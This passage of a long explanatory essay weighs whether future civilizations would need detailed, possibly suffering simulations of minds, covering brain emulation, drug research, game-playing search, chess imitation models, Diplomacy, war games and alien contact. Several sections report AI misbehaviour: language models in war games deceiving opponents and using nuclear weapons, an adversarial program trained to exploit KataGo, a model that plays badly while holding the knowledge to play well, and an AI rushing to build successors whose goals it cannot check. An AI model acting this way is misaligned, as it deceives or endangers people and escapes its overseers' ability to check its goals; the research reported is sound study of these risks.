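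Most experts at the 2007 workshop behind these estimates thought an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and chemistry. The computing power required varies by a factor of ten million within that range, so a computer that could run one person at the level of chemistry could run ten million at the level of spiking neurons. If simulating spiking neurons is enough for a mind to suffer, the simpler models would let a civilization create far more suffering with the same computers.

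Zanichelli and colleagues more recently estimated the computing power needed for two kinds of brain simulation. The simpler kind uses basic spiking neurons, and the other divides each neuron into five electrical compartments. They estimated that a worm or fly brain would fit on one modern graphics processor, a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of them, and a human brain would need a large cluster. The large cluster's capacity would be close to that of xAI's Colossus when it had 100,000 chips and a theoretical peak of about 10^20 calculations per second.

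That is a hundredth of the 2008 estimate for electrical activity, and much of the difference comes from the number of compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15, or about 10,000 per neuron, while five per neuron makes only about 4 × 10^11. Nobody knows whether five are enough. Both newer designs also leave out long-term learning, so the simulated person could not form new memories.

Moving data between chips can limit a simulation more than calculation does. In November 2025, researchers from the United States and Japan presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They ran it on Fugaku, one of the world's largest supercomputers, and it took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

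The main barrier to better brain models at present is a lack of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

### What fly models leave out and still predict

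In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of nearly the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. They took the connections from a real fly's connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, describe the design.

Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rises when signals arrive and leaks away between them. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Suppose a neuron loses 10% of its voltage every millisecond and fires at 10 units. If it receives 4 units every millisecond, its voltage goes from 4 to 7.6 to 10.84, and it fires in the third millisecond. If it receives only 0.9 units each time, its voltage levels off at 9 and it never fires.

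Shiu's team adjusted only one number in the model, which sets how strongly every synapse acts. They tuned it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons produced a realistic response in a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. They left out the shapes of neurons, their ion channels, the direct electrical connections between them, and most effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

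Even so, 91% of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments on real flies. These included which neurons would respond to a taste and whether silencing certain neurons would stop a behaviour. The model also led the team to discover that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. However, the tests mostly concerned the well-studied circuits for feeding and antenna-cleaning, in which a taste or touch leads to a simple movement. The simulated neurons also stay silent until stimulated, unlike those of a living fly.

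Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system, also in 2024. A connectome doesn't show how strong each connection is or how quickly each neuron responds, so they estimated these values by training a network of about 45,000 neurons, wired like the fly's, to detect motion in film scenes. The simulated neurons pass on a continuously varying signal instead of firing. The trained network still reproduced known features of real cells, such as which directions of motion certain cell types prefer. Its success depended heavily on having the right wiring and on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

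Benjamin Cowley and colleagues started from behaviour instead. They recorded 459 pairs of courting flies and genetically silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in each group of males. They trained a network with one unit for each type, setting a unit to zero whenever the training data came from flies with the corresponding neurons silenced. The network's predictions of the real neurons' responses to images had a correlation of 0.35 with recordings. This is impressive for a model trained without any recordings of neurons, but it leaves most of the variation in their activity unexplained, which suggests that matching an animal's behaviour is only a weak guide to its neural activity.

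Wiring isn't enough to predict everything either. In 1986, neuroscientists published the first connectome of a roundworm, which has only about 300 neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the worm reproduce basic behaviours but can predict only a few seconds ahead, and none includes neuropeptides, a large family of chemical signals.

### Understanding as simplification

Gao and Ganguli (2015) argue in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* that scientists could have a perfect simulation of a brain and still not understand it. If the only way to predict an animal's behaviour were to run the simulation, nobody could explain how the brain produces that behaviour. Gao and Ganguli take their standard for understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand an equation when we can say something about its solutions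 without solving it. They think neuroscientists should look for a hierarchy of simpler models that predict behaviour at different levels of detail. These models would show which biological details matter for a given behaviour.

There is some evidence that such models exist. When neuroscientists record hundreds of neurons during a simple task, a few patterns of shared activity usually account for most of the variation. Gao and Ganguli explain this with a quantity they call neuronal task complexity, which is roughly the number of distinct activity patterns that could appear during a task. They proved that it limits how complicated the recordings can be, however many neurons there are. If activity is spread fairly randomly among neurons, the number that scientists need to record grows only with the logarithm of task complexity, so a task that allows 10,000 patterns instead of 100 requires only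 about twice as many neurons.

They tested this on monkeys that reached in one of eight directions. They say recordings in such experiments probably look simple because the tasks are simple. Becoming depressed over a year is far more complicated, and may have no comparably simple description.

People may also need an answer about a brain without needing to understand it. A doctor who needs to know whether a drug will harm a patient could use a correct answer from a program that nobody understands. So Gao and Ganguli's argument shows that detailed simulations aren't sufficient for a science of the mind, but it doesn't show that scientists can do without them. Their comparison with artificial neural networks supports the claim that simulations aren't sufficient. Researchers can inspect every connection in these networks and run any experiment they like, yet in 2015 they still had no meaningful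 understanding of how the networks work.

### Neural emulators

*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes aiming for prediction without explanation. A neural emulator is a model that learns from recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour. One part predicts the brain's next state from earlier ones. Other parts translate that state into what the animal does or, in people, what they would report experiencing. Despite its name, the emulator is a learned substitute, with none of the brain's wiring or chemistry built into it.

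The nearest existing example may be a model of mouse visual cortex that Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published in 2025. They trained it on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice that watched film clips. It accurately predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and to unfamiliar images such as moving dots, and it needed little extra training to predict responses in new mice. It could also help the researchers predict neurons' cell types and connections, although they gave it no anatomical information. But it covers only vision and can't predict what a mouse will do next or how a drug would affect the animal.

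Mitelut thinks laboratories could collect enough data to model a whole animal. Recording 128 brain regions in each of 15 rodents 1,000 times a second for two years would provide about 120 trillion readings, which is similar to estimates of how many pieces of text were used to train GPT-4. This comparison overstates how much information the recordings hold, though, because two readings a thousandth of a second apart are often nearly the same.

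The most important part of the proposal for the bargain is Mitelut's conjecture that experiences depend on which neural states occur, not on what causes them. If so, a sufficiently accurate emulator might have the experiences it predicts. Surgeons can produce emotions, images and an urge to act by applying electric current to the brains of awake patients. But these patients have living brains, which may supply whatever else experience requires, so the evidence doesn't show that a program could have experiences without a living brain. If Mitelut is right, replacing whole brain emulations with neural emulators would not prevent suffering.

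### Whether simple models need detailed ones first

Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because at first nobody will know what is safe to leave out. Ideally, they say, scientists would build a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and test simpler versions against it. A civilization might then have to simulate some minds in detail to learn how to avoid doing so for others.

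Real brains can serve as the standard for many purposes. Shiu's team checked their model against living flies, without first having to build a more detailed simulation. But simulations have one great advantage over living brains, which are never in quite the same state twice. Scientists can return a simulation to exactly the same state and change one thing at a time.

Scientists can also study the details one part at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that simulations of individual atoms will help set the parameters of simpler neuron models, although nobody could simulate a whole brain atom by atom. A detailed simulation of one ion channel or synapse contains no mind, and once scientists know how the part behaves, they can replace the simulation with a summary of its behavior. This method could fail where parts affect each other across the whole brain, as they do when a neuromodulator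 reaches many regions at once.

Another option is to do the detailed work on small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting everything measurable about worms, young zebrafish and flies, finding out which factors an emulation needs, and applying the lessons to mammals. They admit that the worm has no clear counterparts to many higher mental functions. Scientists could learn a lot about synapses from it without learning what matters in human grief. An emulated fly already fits on a single chip, but people who believe that flies and fish can suffer would object to emulating them.

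A civilization of digital minds would have a better source of data. It could ask some of its citizens for permission to record everything that happens in their minds as they go about their lives. Scientists could use these complete measurements of real minds to build and test coarser models, without creating any new minds. Volunteers could also agree to mild experiments, as human volunteers do now. The data would not cover experiences that nobody would volunteer for.

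### Pain, mental illness and drugs

Much of the science of pain concerns parts of the body that can't feel anything on their own. Suzetrigine, a painkiller that American regulators approved in January 2025, blocks a sodium channel that certain nerves use to send pain signals towards the spinal cord. Chemists can find out whether a compound blocks the channel by testing it on cells in a dish.

How much relief a patient gets is harder to predict. In December 2024, the drug's maker, Vertex, announced the results of a trial on people with sciatica, a nerve pain that runs from the lower back into the leg. Suzetrigine reduced their pain by about two points on a scale from 0 to 10, but so did a placebo. No model of a sodium channel could have predicted the placebo's effect. A statistician with records of earlier trials might have estimated it fairly well, but to explain how a patient's expectations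 reduce pain, scientists need to study a brain that has expectations.

Today's large brain models would be little use for studying depression or schizophrenia. Many medicines for these illnesses act on serotonin or dopamine, and antidepressants usually take weeks to work. The models mostly omit neuromodulators and long-term learning. In Shiu's model, dopamine simply excites other neurons, so the model could not simulate a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor and spares another.

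Modellers could add types of receptor without adding every other detail, if they knew which receptors mattered. But a new drug might act on something they had left out, and learned substitutes could not have been trained on examples of its effects. Detail is therefore most valuable for drugs and illnesses unlike any on record.

Even then, coarse models could greatly reduce the number of simulated patients. Testing 10,000 candidate drugs on 100 simulated patients each would require a million patients. If models of cells and organs first eliminated all but 20 of the drugs, the tests would require only 2,000.

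Scientists also need to make each discovery only once. A civilization spread across a million stars could run one drug trial and send the results everywhere. Its need for simulated patients would depend on how many unanswered questions it had, and would not automatically grow as it expanded. New kinds of minds would raise new questions, but many of those minds might be digital, and their engineers could often find a fault by reading the code.

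### Consciousness

It may be impossible to study consciousness fully without a conscious subject. But running a detailed simulation would not settle whether the simulation was conscious, because a faithful emulation of a person would claim to have experiences whether or not it had any. Sandberg and Bostrom set conscious experience aside as a criterion for a successful emulation because it raises philosophical questions. They do think enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that different physical systems can have the same mental states.

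Emulations would be more useful for finding out which processes accompany which reported experiences. Scientists could switch off one process, ask the subject what changed, and then switch the process back on. With human volunteers, they can do this only crudely, using anaesthetics or magnetic pulses. The middle form of the simulation ban would forbid such experiments on any sentient emulation, while the narrow form would allow them if the subject did not suffer.

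A middle-width ban could therefore hold back the science that its inspectors need to recognize sentient programs. Allowing a few experiments on willing, contented emulations could greatly reduce what expansionists give up by accepting the ban, because inspectors could then clear more of the models that expansionists want to use.

### Removing the suffering

Scientists might try to remove a simulated subject's suffering and keep everything else. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a modest version of this, in which an emulated body could feel pain from excessive force or heat but may not need to feel it from simulated inflammation.

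Whether such a subject would provide valid data depends on the question being studied. Neuroscientists have long faced a similar problem with anaesthetized animals. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats respond to edges at particular angles, and later work on awake animals confirmed this. But researchers can't use an anaesthetized animal to study how its activity affects what it sees. In 2010, Cristopher Niell and Michael Stryker found that neurons in the visual cortex of mice responded more than twice as strongly when the mice were running as when they stood still. Similarly, a simulated subject that never felt pain or fear might be suitable for studying how people recognize shapes but give misleading results about how they learn to avoid danger.

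Scientists studying pain could try to keep the sensation and remove the distress. Some people with brain damage have a condition called pain asymbolia, in which they recognize pain but are not bothered by it. A simulated subject with this condition could help scientists learn how the brain locates an injury or judges its severity, but would be useless for testing a drug meant to make pain less distressing.

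It would also be hard to prove that removing the suffering has not distorted the results. The direct test is to compare the altered subject with an unaltered one, which would suffer. Scientists could instead check whether altered subjects respond as expected to drugs that doctors already use. If they do, that would be a good reason to trust the results for similar drugs, but a weaker reason to trust them for a drug that works in a new way.

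Some illnesses consist largely of suffering. A study of what triggers depression could stop each simulation at the first signs of it, but a study of whether a treatment cures severe depression needs subjects who are severely depressed. These could be real patients, since some will volunteer in the hope of getting better for as long as the illness exists, and the treatment won't be needed after that. Simulated patients would still let scientists test thousands of treatments at once and find a cure years earlier. A ban would delay the cure by those years, both for the expansionists and for the real patients waiting for it.

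## Opponents in games and war

A general studies an enemy commander's mind to predict what the enemy will do next, and a coarse-grained model may predict this as well as a detailed one.

Tomasik expects that AIs at war would need detailed simulations. He imagines them playing out large numbers of hypothetical battles with a much improved form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game programs use to look ahead. He argues that these simulations would have to be detailed to be accurate, and would therefore matter morally far more than the crude battles in today's computer games. He thinks something better will probably replace tree search, but that planning will always need some sort of simulation.

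The history of game programs supports his prediction that planners will keep simulating, but it gives much less support to his claim that the simulations must be detailed.

### How tree search works

A Go program can't examine every way a game might continue, so it builds a tree of possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. It repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. It starts from the present position and follows the tree downwards, choosing the move with the best score at each position.
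2. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it adds it.
3. It estimates who is winning there. Early programs used a rollout, which means playing the game through to its end with quick, partly random moves.
4. It updates the record of every move on the path with the result.

The program then plays the move it has tried most often. One simple version of the score in step 1 is

w/n + √(ln N ÷ n)

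where a move has led to w wins in n tries, and N is the number of tries of all moves from that position. Suppose move A has won 6 times out of 10 and move B has won 2 out of 4. A scores 0.60 + 0.51 = 1.11 and B scores 0.50 + 0.81 = 1.31. The program tries B next, although A has won more often, because it knows less about B.

A game-playing program has to choose the opponent's moves as well as its own, and it normally assumes the opponent would choose the same way the program does. Even the early programs, which simulated whole games, contained nothing resembling an opponent's mind.

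### From rollouts to learned estimates

Rollouts are a poor way to judge a Go position because the simulated players are so weak. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, averaged the rollout result with the estimate of a neural network trained to predict who would win. DeepMind found that this worked better than either one alone. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, dropped rollouts and relied on its network's estimate. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, but DeepMind had also changed the network and the training, so the score doesn't measure the effect of dropping rollouts.

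Both programs still looked ahead using the exact rules of Go. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, looks ahead using a model it learned. It turns the board into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and learns how each possible move would change those numbers. From each hidden state it predicts which move to play, who will win and any points scored along the way. Its training doesn't require the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

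MuZero used its learned model to examine 800 simulated continuations per move and slightly outperformed AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that had the real rules. It still kept up when both programs had ten seconds per move, about 100 times longer than MuZero had during training. Planning helped less in Atari games, where the gains levelled off at around 100 continuations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate there. A planner can therefore do without most of the detail in a simulation, but errors in its abstract model limit how much it gains from looking further ahead.

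The leading chess programs of 2026 still search through possible moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a better neural network for the tree-search program Leela Chess Zero. The network raised the program's rating by more than 100 points by judging positions better, not by simulating games in more detail. A player with a 100-point advantage can expect to take about 64% of the points in a match. Versions of the improved program beat Stockfish, the usual champion, in major computer tournaments.

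Some robots plan in a similar way. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, predicts how a learned summary of a robot's camera image would change after each possible movement. In Meta's tests, planning an action this way took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated future video frames.

Detailed simulations are still useful for training. MuZero learned its abstract model from millions of games played under the exact rules, and Google DeepMind's 2025 model Genie 3 generates explorable worlds for training agents. A military planner might likewise need one batch of detailed simulations to learn from, as the protein model BioEmu did, but war has no exact rules from which to generate them.

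### What a battle simulation has to contain

Military analysts have modeled battles without simulating minds for over a century. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for two forces exchanging fire, in which each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies still firing. If soldiers on both sides are equally effective, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant. An army of 1,000 that fights an army of 800 to the end should therefore have √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 survivors. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that equations of this kind could closely follow American losses on Iwo Jima, although he had to estimate how effective each side's soldiers were from data on the same battle.

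Such equations don't predict when an army will surrender or where it will attack. In 1940 the Allies had more tanks than Germany on the western front, but France fell in six weeks, largely because the main German attack came through the Ardennes and French commanders responded too slowly. A model of the campaign would have needed to predict the commanders' decisions well, but not to simulate every soldier's thoughts. Morale depends on the soldiers too, but a planner might treat it statistically, as an insurer treats deaths. So even when psychology decides a war, a planner may need to model only a few minds rather than millions, and the value of simulating those few in detail depends on how well coarser models predict them.

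### Predicting human chess moves

Chess offers an unusually good test of such predictions, because websites have recorded billions of games and measure their players' skill. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) presented Maia, a neural network trained to predict the move a person will play rather than to find the best move. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games by players of similar strength.

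Maia's versions predicted up to 52.9% of human moves. Leela, which plays to win, matched at most 46%, and Stockfish at most 41%. Limiting how far Stockfish looked ahead weakened it but did not make it play more like a human. Its strongest version predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than its weaker versions did, even though it played far better than those players. Adding tree search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. A later method that keeps the search close to human habits has improved predictions slightly.

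Monroe and colleagues compared Maia and its successors on the same 884,049 positions. Allie is a separate system that reads a game as a sequence of moves, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose language model.

| Model | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
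| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

It is unclear whether these figures are low, because nobody knows how high they could go. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes this measure because it ignores the natural variability of human choices. A program can predict such choices better only if it learns more about the player or the moment, as with survey answers that change from day to day.

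Even the time left on the clock can help a model predict a chess player's moves. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two otherwise similar models, only one of which was given the time left. That model correctly predicted 0.73 percentage points more moves overall, and 2.45 points more when players had less than 5% of their time left. Under that time pressure, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, compared with 11.4% for the model with the clock and 9.5% for the one without it. When Dziwniel and Lu changed the clock input to show plenty of time, the first model blundered on only 9.0%. A small piece of information about the player's situation therefore reproduced an effect of stress without simulating what stress does to a brain.

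Data on a particular player also helps predict that player's moves. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) introduced models of individual players that could also identify who had made a set of moves. According to *Matilda* (2026), adapting Maia to one person improves its accuracy by 4 to 5 points but requires at least 5,000 of that person's games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports a gain of about 1.9 points from 20 games, by starting from players with similar styles. A commander who has fought three battles leaves far less evidence, although a planner could also use letters, speeches and exercises.

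Maia-2 can also imitate a weak player without reproducing how one thinks. It learned to play badly at low skill settings even though its network contained the information needed to play well. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, chose positions in which the model blundered when set to novice level but found the best move when set to expert level. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, whatever level the model was imitating. Jiao and colleagues raised the share of best moves at the lowest level from 14.4% to 82.8% by retraining only the network's final layer.

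This is good evidence that accurate predictions don't require a copy of the predicted person's thinking. It doesn't prove that Maia-2 differs from novices in this way, because nobody has read the same concepts from a novice's brain, and people also overlook threats they could have recognized. For the simulation ban, the result means that an inspector can't infer what is inside a model from how well it imitates someone. A model might play a frightened soldier convincingly without containing any fear, or contain fear that it doesn't show.

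### Cicero

Commanders and governments negotiate, unlike chess players. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control European powers, make private, non-binding agreements and then move simultaneously. In 2022 Meta published Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy with people in ordinary written English.

Cicero used records of about 40,000 human games that included the players' messages. At each turn it did roughly the following:

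1. It predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, based on what people had done in similar situations.
2. It revised these predictions by assuming that each player looks for better moves without straying too far from normal human play, and it chose its own move in response.
3. A language model wrote messages that fitted the plan, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or strategically unwise.

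In simplified form, step 2 gives each move a probability proportional to

h × e^(u/λ)

where h is the probability that a typical person would make the move, u is how much the player would gain from it and λ is how strongly the program trusts human habits. Suppose people in a neighbour's position attack 20% of the time, and attacking would gain the neighbour one unit. If λ is 1, the predicted chance of an attack rises to 40%. If λ is 0.5, it rises to 65%. The neighbour's ambition and loyalty enter the calculation only through these few numbers.

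Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an anonymous online league, against 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games and concluded that Cicero won mainly through good strategy and was much less capable at deceiving and persuading people. A more detailed model of its opponents might have helped it deceive and persuade them, but Cicero could beat most of them without one.

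Cicero did need some model of human beings. An earlier Meta program learned Diplomacy only by playing against itself, and its strategy did not fit with those of programs that had learned from people. A civilization would face the same problem with a rival whose customs it had never observed.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have also had language models play national leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five models each run a simulated world of eight countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

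Neither study can establish how human leaders would act. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people more directly by giving language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China they had given 214 national security experts. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed from them in many particular choices. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Having the models simulate the players' discussions before deciding changed the results, but the simulated players were implausibly agreeable, so the more elaborate simulation was still not a good copy of a human team.

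Nobody can check these results against a real nuclear war between great powers, because there hasn't been one, and the experts were also only playing a game. A detailed simulation of real leaders might reveal errors in the language models, but its designers would have just as little evidence about how leaders behave after missiles are launched.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Learned estimates, though successful elsewhere, can fail against an opponent trained to exploit them. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program specifically to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play, even though human amateurs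 could beat the attacker.

It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the tactic from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

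KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But researchers could train new attackers. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own: alternating nine rounds of attack and defence, and building a Go program with a different type of neural network. The table combines results from both papers for attacks on rings of stones.

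| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after extra training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more of it | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

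The repairs made attacks take more compute but didn't stop them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they thought training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

A military planner that relied on learned estimates could have similar blind spots, and its enemies would have good reason to look for them. Having KataGo simulate roughly 2,400 times as many positions reduced the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%, and each move then took more than an hour even on fast consumer hardware. KataGo's simulation of the game was already exact, since it included every rule and the position of every stone, but its evaluation of rings was wrong. Simulating a more lifelike opponent would have helped only if that opponent used the attacker's trick.

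Wang and colleagues' attacks on KataGo directly tested how much it helps to simulate an opponent's thinking. When the attacker looked ahead, it could either take KataGo's moves straight from KataGo's network or reproduce KataGo's whole search. Reproducing the search is more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by 4,096 against an opponent that examines 4,096 positions per move. An early attacker, which used a different trick, played a version of KataGo that examined only eight positions per move. It won 88% of games when it simulated the full search and 15% when it used only the network. The later ring attacker did so well using only the network that full simulation added nothing against versions of KataGo that examined eight to 128 positions per move. The 97% result also came from using only the network.

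But even the method that takes less computation uses part of the opponent, and the attackers learned by playing many games against complete copies of KataGo. If KataGo had been sentient, that training would have meant running a captive mind again and again to find its weaknesses. A coarse model might not have revealed the ring trick, since people had used KataGo itself for years without noticing it. An AI that obtained a copy of a rival could have a similar motive to experiment on it. The researcher who learned the trick from game records showed that the copy is no longer needed once the weakness is known.

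### Opponents who know they are being modelled

Players change how they play based on what they know about their opponent. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) gave their chess model both players' ratings because people may play more cautiously against a strong opponent and more aggressively against a weak one. An opponent who knows that someone is predicting them can also try to make the prediction useless.

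Suppose a navy raids one of two harbours every night and chooses the northern one 70% of the time. A defender who knows only this figure guards the north and stops 70% of the raids. A detailed simulation of the admiral might predict 95% of the choices, which adds 25 percentage points. If the admiral finds out and starts tossing a coin just before sailing, both defenders stop half the raids. The added value of detail has fallen to zero, and the defence against it cost the admiral one coin. (It would cost more if the northern harbour were the better target, because the admiral would then have to attack the other one more often than he'd like.)

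A defender can also protect itself without predicting anyone. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. It approximated an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, however well they understand it. Wang and colleagues suggest that related methods might make Go programs harder to exploit. The guarantee holds only when there are two sides and one side's gain is the other's loss. It doesn't cover nuclear war, which both sides can lose, or a game like Diplomacy, where success depends on whom the other players trust.

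In those cases there is an argument for simulating the opponent in detail. Records of an opponent's past behaviour become less useful once it learns about the model and changes tactics, but a faithful copy given the same information should change tactics in the same way. The copy also has to be up to date. Wang and colleagues found that a trick learned against an early version of KataGo did not work well against later versions, and that the ring attack, which worked on the latest version, did poorly against the early one. A rival AI could likewise retrain itself every week, making its enemies' copies of it outdated. Its choices may also depend on what it expects its enemy to do, so the copy would need an accurate model of the enemy who is simulating it.

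Some rivals want others to predict them. A government that relies on deterrence needs its enemies to believe that it will retaliate, so it has reason to publish its commitments and admit inspectors. Similarly, an AI could let others read its code. But a rival planning a surprise attack will hide its plans and guard its code. Anyone trying to simulate it would have to guess at its mind from its behaviour, and adding detail to the simulation would not correct a wrong guess. Evidence would be scarcest for a rival that nobody has met.

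## Alien civilizations and the re-running of evolution

A civilization that expands through space for hundreds of millions of years may eventually meet others, although nobody has yet found a sign of any. Long before then, it would have to decide how fast to expand, what share of its resources to devote to defence, and whether to prepare for war or trade. It would therefore want to know how common, strong and hostile other civilizations are, and what they value.

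Not knowing how far away aliens are could lead a civilization to make rash decisions. Tomasik reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even an AI with no rivals on Earth might feel pressure from possible alien competitors and rush to build more powerful successors without being able to check that they shared its goals. An AI that knew its nearest neighbours were a billion light years away could take its time.

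Suppose defences use 2% of a civilization's resources, and a hostile neighbour would take 40% from a civilization without them. Defences are worth building if the chance of meeting such a neighbour is above 5%. If the best coarse-grained model leaves that chance equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the average is 6%, so the civilization will build them. If a simulation showed which figure was right, the civilization could go without defences when the chance was 2%, for an expected loss of 0.8%. Averaged over both cases, its expected loss, including resources used for defences, would fall from 2% to 1.4%. For a civilization that owned a million galaxies, that would be worth 6,000 galaxies.

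### Cooperation without contact

Many civilizations will never exchange a signal, because the expansion of space carries them apart too fast. In 2017 Oesterheld argued that they might cooperate anyway. He assumed that the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason about this question much as we do. If we decide to promote their values in our region, that is evidence that they have decided to promote our values in theirs. Evidential decision theorists can accept this reasoning, but causal decision theorists reject it, as with Newcomb's problem.

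Suppose each civilization can spend part of its resources on something worth 1 to itself or something worth 5 to another civilization. If they all help each other, each gets 5 instead of 1. But they have to guess what the others want, and a wrong guess is worthless. If each guess is right with probability r, helping is better when 5 × r > 1, which means guessing right more than one time in five.

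Oesterheld's proposal also doesn't require knowing about any particular partner. A civilization would try to serve the values of all the cooperating agents together, so it would need to know how common different values are. The proposal's weakest part may be its assumption that distant agents' choices are linked. Tomasik considered whether humanity's staying home would make aliens more likely to do the same, and thought the effect was probably small.

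*The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a more demanding version in which two agents each have perfect copies of both their minds, so they can hold the same negotiation separately and be confident of reaching the same result. Civilizations that have never been in contact cannot get these copies. Simulating possible histories would give them examples of what a partner might be like, but not a copy of the actual partner. If 40 yes-or-no facts about a partner's history are unknown and each answer is equally likely, about one simulated history in a trillion will match them all.

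### Proposals to re-run evolution

Tomasik suggested that a superintelligence might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what sorts of aliens exist. Sotala and Gloor gave the related purpose of locating the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to develop into a civilization that spreads through space. If the main obstacle comes early, such as at the origin of life, there will be few other civilizations at any level of development. If it comes late, many planets may produce societies like ours that then destroy themselves or never spread through space.

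*Our Reality*, a post on an online forum, develops the idea in more detail while arguing that we are probably living in such a simulation. It imagines a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet rival AIs and wants to know what they will value. Possible AI designs are enormously varied, but evolved species are probably less so. The paperclip maximizer therefore simulates many evolved species up to the point where they build a superintelligence, and records what kind they build. It gives extra weight to species that arise early, since their AIs would have had time to claim the most space. It stops each run before the new AI becomes powerful, because simulating a superintelligence would take a lot of computation and might be dangerous.

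The post concedes that its paperclip maximizer might not need conscious subjects in its simulations, and might find it more efficient to estimate the range of AIs directly. One commenter pointed out that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule, and that far simpler simulations, perhaps with no conscious beings in them, might predict roughly what kind of AI humans would build. Another thought it might be enough to simulate the people directly involved in building it. If the simulators stopped each run early, they would know who built the AI and how, but they would still have to work out what it would do a billion years later, which is what they wanted to know.

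Historians could use similar simulations. Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* gives the example of studying what caused the First World War. One simulation would be enough to watch the war, but to find its causes, researchers would need a very large number of simulations with different starting conditions, each containing its own version of the war.

### What the runs would cost

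In the 2003 version of his simulation argument, Bostrom estimated the computing needed to simulate the mental lives of everyone who has ever lived. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second for each brain, and gave the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations. His factors multiply to about 15 times as much, but this hardly affects his argument. He expected simulating the surroundings to add little to the total, because simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars very crudely and fill in microscopic details only when somebody looked.

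Bostrom used a rough figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. At the high end of his range, simulating human history would take it

10^36 ÷ 10^42 = 10^-6 seconds

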